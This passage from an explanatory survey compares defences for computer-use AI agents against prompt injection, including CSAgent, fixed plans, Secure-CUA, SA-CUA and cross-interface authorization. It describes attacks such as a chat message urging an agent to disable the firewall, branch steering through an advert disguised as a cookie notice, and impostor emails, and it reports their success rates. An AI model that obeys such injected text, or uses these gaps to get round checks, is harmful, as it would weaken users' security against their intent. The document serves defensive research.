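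On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools with defined functions, CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.18% to 1.97%. For the command line and Android apps, Gong and colleagues paired users' requests with actions that did not fit them, instead of running live attacks. CSAgent let through 0.11% of these actions on the command line and 1.21% in Android apps. The paper's overall figure of 99.36% blocked is based on the geometric mean of the three rates, which gives less weight to the worst one. An ordinary average would give 98.9%.

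With CSAgent, the loss of completed tasks was below 5% on the command line and in Android apps. On AgentDojo, the share of users' tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. Many of these tasks depended on emails or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. The researchers ended a task at the first failed check, but a real user could have allowed the action and let the agent continue. Some of the lost tasks would then prompt the user for approval instead of ending, which risks approval fatigue.

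CSAgent has not been tested on a desktop operated by mouse and keyboard. Most makers of commercial desktop programs do not publish their source code, so they would have to supply the list of functions themselves. Someone must also write a correct rule for every dangerous control. Gong and colleagues found gaps in the rules their language model wrote. After one round of corrections, CSAgent blocked every attack in their tests, but this does not show how many gaps new attacks would expose.

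### Plans fixed before the agent sees the screen

Foerster and colleagues split the agent into two models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task without seeing the screen. The other finds information on the screen that the program needs, such as where a button is, but it cannot add or change steps.

The planner cannot predict exactly what will be on the screen, so it writes alternatives for the situations it can anticipate. At each stage, the program requests a description of the screen and checks it against a condition, such as whether the settings window is open. If the condition is met, the program continues with the next step; otherwise it follows another branch, which might open the window and check again. An average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches. Roughly half of a plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never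 used.

This design completely prevents one kind of attack, in which text on the screen adds a step to the plan, such as sending an email. A person or another program can also inspect the whole plan before it starts, so a single specific approval prompt could replace a long series of them.

An attacker can still send the program down the wrong branch by causing a false answer to one of its queries, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included an ordinary step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and was taken to another site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking an independent model for a second opinion, but neither defence was reliable.

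A false answer can also make a correct step act on the wrong object. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (*Secure-CUA*, 2026) tested a fixed plan that was supposed to upvote a forum post. Misleading content on the page caused the agent to downvote a different post in four of five runs, although the plan followed the correct branch throughout. Both demonstrations took place on web pages, but settings windows often have several similar switches close together, so a misplaced click there could do real harm.

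Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to follow a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues measured this on desktop tasks from OSWorld. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 28% in a single attempt. The researchers emphasize a higher figure, the 57% of tasks for which at least one of five attempts succeeded. But someone has to recognize which attempt worked, and the failed attempts may have changed settings.

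Much of the loss occurs because some tasks cannot be planned without first seeing the files or the screen. If a user asks an agent to set up a printer according to a PDF, the planner would need to read the PDF to know the steps. Vague requests are also difficult. The instruction for one OSWorld task is just "Increase font here", so the planner has to prepare for many programs and many meanings of "here".

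Secure-CUA, a system by Choudhary and colleagues, fails far fewer tasks by writing a small program for each action instead of one for the whole task. It hides the untrusted parts of the screen, such as customer reviews and advertisements, and shows the planner the rest, so the planner can respond to whichever window is open. If the planner needs hidden content, it must decide beforehand what to ask about that content and how to use the answer. For example, when a user wants to copy a review into a product's description, the review can determine what the agent types but not which field it types in.

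On 400 website tasks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a fixed plan. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. The researchers did not measure an attack success rate, but they proved that the design resists such attacks as long as its rules hide everything an attacker controls. They wrote those rules by hand. Secure-CUA has not been tested on desktop programs.

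### Checks on each click and keystroke

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, applied a similar idea to the whole desktop. Their system, SA-CUA, initially hides the contents of every window and reveals only what its rules mark as trusted. It bases these rules on the accessibility tree, the description of a window that screen readers use. The model that proposes the rules sees the tree's structure but not its text, so text in a window cannot lead it to mark that window as trusted.

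Ordinary code then checks each action before it reaches the computer. It blocks clicks in hidden areas and typing into hidden fields, so the planner cannot press a button in a stranger's message.

Many tasks still require some information from untrusted content. If a user wants to email a report to a colleague, the agent might find the address in an earlier message, which could come from an impostor. A separate model reads the address, but the planner receives only a placeholder. Before the agent can use the address, ordinary code has to match it against a trusted source, such as the user's contact list. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot get a different address through. Users have to set up the trusted contacts and websites once.

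Before the agent starts, another check sends back requests that are too vague to verify. It rejects "Follow the instructions on screen" because that request lets whoever wrote the instructions decide the entire task. It accepts "Install the package that prints colored output to the terminal" because the system can check whether the package it finds fits that description.

None of the attacks in 185 hostile tasks succeeded against SA-CUA, while success rates against the unprotected agents ranged from 4.8% to 46.2% across the three sets of tasks. If the tasks were independent and typical of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 1.6% would be compatible with that result. The guarantee also depends on what the system trusts. Seip and colleagues let it rely on GitHub to confirm the names of software projects, although anyone can publish there. The guarantee does not cover private information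 that the agent reveals by mistake.

When attackers had mixed a harmful step into instructions that the user needed, SA-CUA completed moderately fewer of the users' tasks than the unprotected agent did (81.5% to 86.2%, compared with 95.4% to 98.5%). The drop was larger on 36 ordinary desktop tasks from OSWorld. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the unprotected agent completed 21 tasks, SA-CUA completed 14, and an agent following a fixed plan completed three. Some tasks required the agent to act on information that no trusted source could confirm. In a separate test with the same model, SA-CUA's rules also hid about 62% of the elements that it could safely have shown.

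### Turning on automatic updates

Suppose a user writes, "Turn on automatic updates." The agent opens the system settings, and a chat notification appears in which a stranger claims that updates will fail unless the firewall is off. The update and firewall switches are in the same settings program. None of the studies tested this case, but their designs imply the results below. The last column assumes that the user wrote only "Get updates working".

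| Design | The update switch | The firewall switch | With the vague request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions predicted from the request | Permits | Permits if one permission covers all system settings, otherwise refuses | May grant permission for the firewall too |
| Policy tied to the app and its state | Permits | Refuses or asks the user, if the rule is correct | May apply looser rules meant for troubleshooting |
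| Fixed plan | Permits, as a planned step | Allows no such step, but a misplaced click could still reach it | May include a firewall step that the message can trigger |
| Checks on each action | Permits if the switch is visible | Hides the message, but would permit a click on the real switch | May return the request to the user |

When permissions are predicted from the request, the result depends on how finely someone has divided them. A permission that covers only update settings would protect the firewall if the software could also identify which switch the agent was about to click. Noyan's design cannot do this because it was built for named tools.

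CSAgent can identify the switch, so it would detect that the agent was about to turn off the firewall when the request had nothing to do with firewalls. It would also catch the agent clicking the wrong switch by mistake, because the rule applies whatever the reason for the click. But if the developers had marked the firewall switch as harmless, CSAgent would let the click through.

Under a fixed plan, the agent would open the update settings, check whether automatic updates were off, turn them on and check again. The message could not add a step, but it could cause the model that reads the screen to report wrongly that updates were already on, and the agent would then stop without changing anything. In the worst case, that model would return the position of the firewall switch instead of the update switch.

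SA-CUA protects the firewall by hiding the notification, so the planner has no reason to change the firewall setting. The check on clicks would probably treat the real firewall switch as trusted, because the switch belongs to the operating system, so it would not stop the planner from turning the firewall off for another reason. SA-CUA therefore protects better against hostile text than against the agent's own mistakes.

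A fixed plan protects least when the user's request is vague. If the user asks the agent to fix updates, the planner could reasonably include a branch that turns off the firewall to test whether it is blocking them. An attacker could then trigger that branch with a message claiming that the firewall is the problem, without having to add an instruction. A person who reads the plan before it runs might notice the branch and remove it.

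A request to "do what the message says" would be worse, because it gives the stranger's text the user's authority. SA-CUA should return that request to the user before the agent starts. CSAgent would probably find no matching purpose and ask the user about the firewall. The request would provide almost no basis for a fixed plan, and a model predicting permissions could only guess.

### Other routes to the same setting

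The agent could also turn off the firewall with a typed command instead of the switch. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that a sound check on one route is useless if another route leads to the same change.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to list every known route to a protected change and translate each attempt into a common description, such as "turn off the firewall", so that the same policy applies to all routes. An approval is valid for only one route, because a command may have different default options from a settings switch that makes the same change. The system checks again just before the change, in case something has happened since the approval. It protects only the routes on the list, and they tested it on a model deployment with 60 routes, not with a working agent.

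CSAgent has separate rules for screens, commands and defined tools. SA-CUA has no separate tool for commands, so its planner has to type them into a terminal window, where the checks on keystrokes apply.

### Results on desktops and elsewhere

Only Foerster et al. and Seip et al. measured task completion on real desktop applications. The other designs may work there too, but they were tested in easier or different settings.

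| Design | What the researchers tested | Result against attacks | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | Written requests for 15 defined tool permissions | Not tested | 23 of 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed |
| Gong and colleagues | Command line, defined tools and Android apps | 1.97% succeeded on defined tools, down from 47.18% | Under 5% lost on the command line and Android, more on defined tools |
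| Foerster and colleagues | Desktop applications, with attacks on web pages | No added steps, but branch steering succeeded | 28% of the tasks Claude could do unprotected, in one attempt |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Websites | Proof under stated assumptions | 53.55%, against 55.12% unprotected |
| Seip and colleagues | Desktop applications and websites | None of 185 attacks succeeded | 31% to 39% of ordinary desktop tasks, against 58% unprotected |

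The figures for fixed plans vary widely between studies, partly because the studies used different planning models. Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planner mattered more than the quality of the model that interprets the screen. The studies also differed in which tasks they counted. Foerster and colleagues counted only tasks that the unprotected agent could do, while Seip and colleagues included tasks that it failed.

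None of these studies reports results for security settings alone. Fixed plans may work better for changing settings than the averages suggest, because the steps are usually known in advance and require reading little text written by strangers. Even an early version of the planner, which failed at most tasks, could change a font size or install a browser extension. An agent could use a fixed plan whenever the user asks for a specific change to a setting, and otherwise work more flexibly without access to protected settings.

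A better model might offer similar protection without failing any of the user's tasks. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on two Claude models through Anthropic's standard interface, with its usual safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten user tasks. Two attacks, both emails from an impostor, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. But if each attack had a 25% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in 18, so the result for Opus 5 is much weaker evidence than 185 failed attacks.
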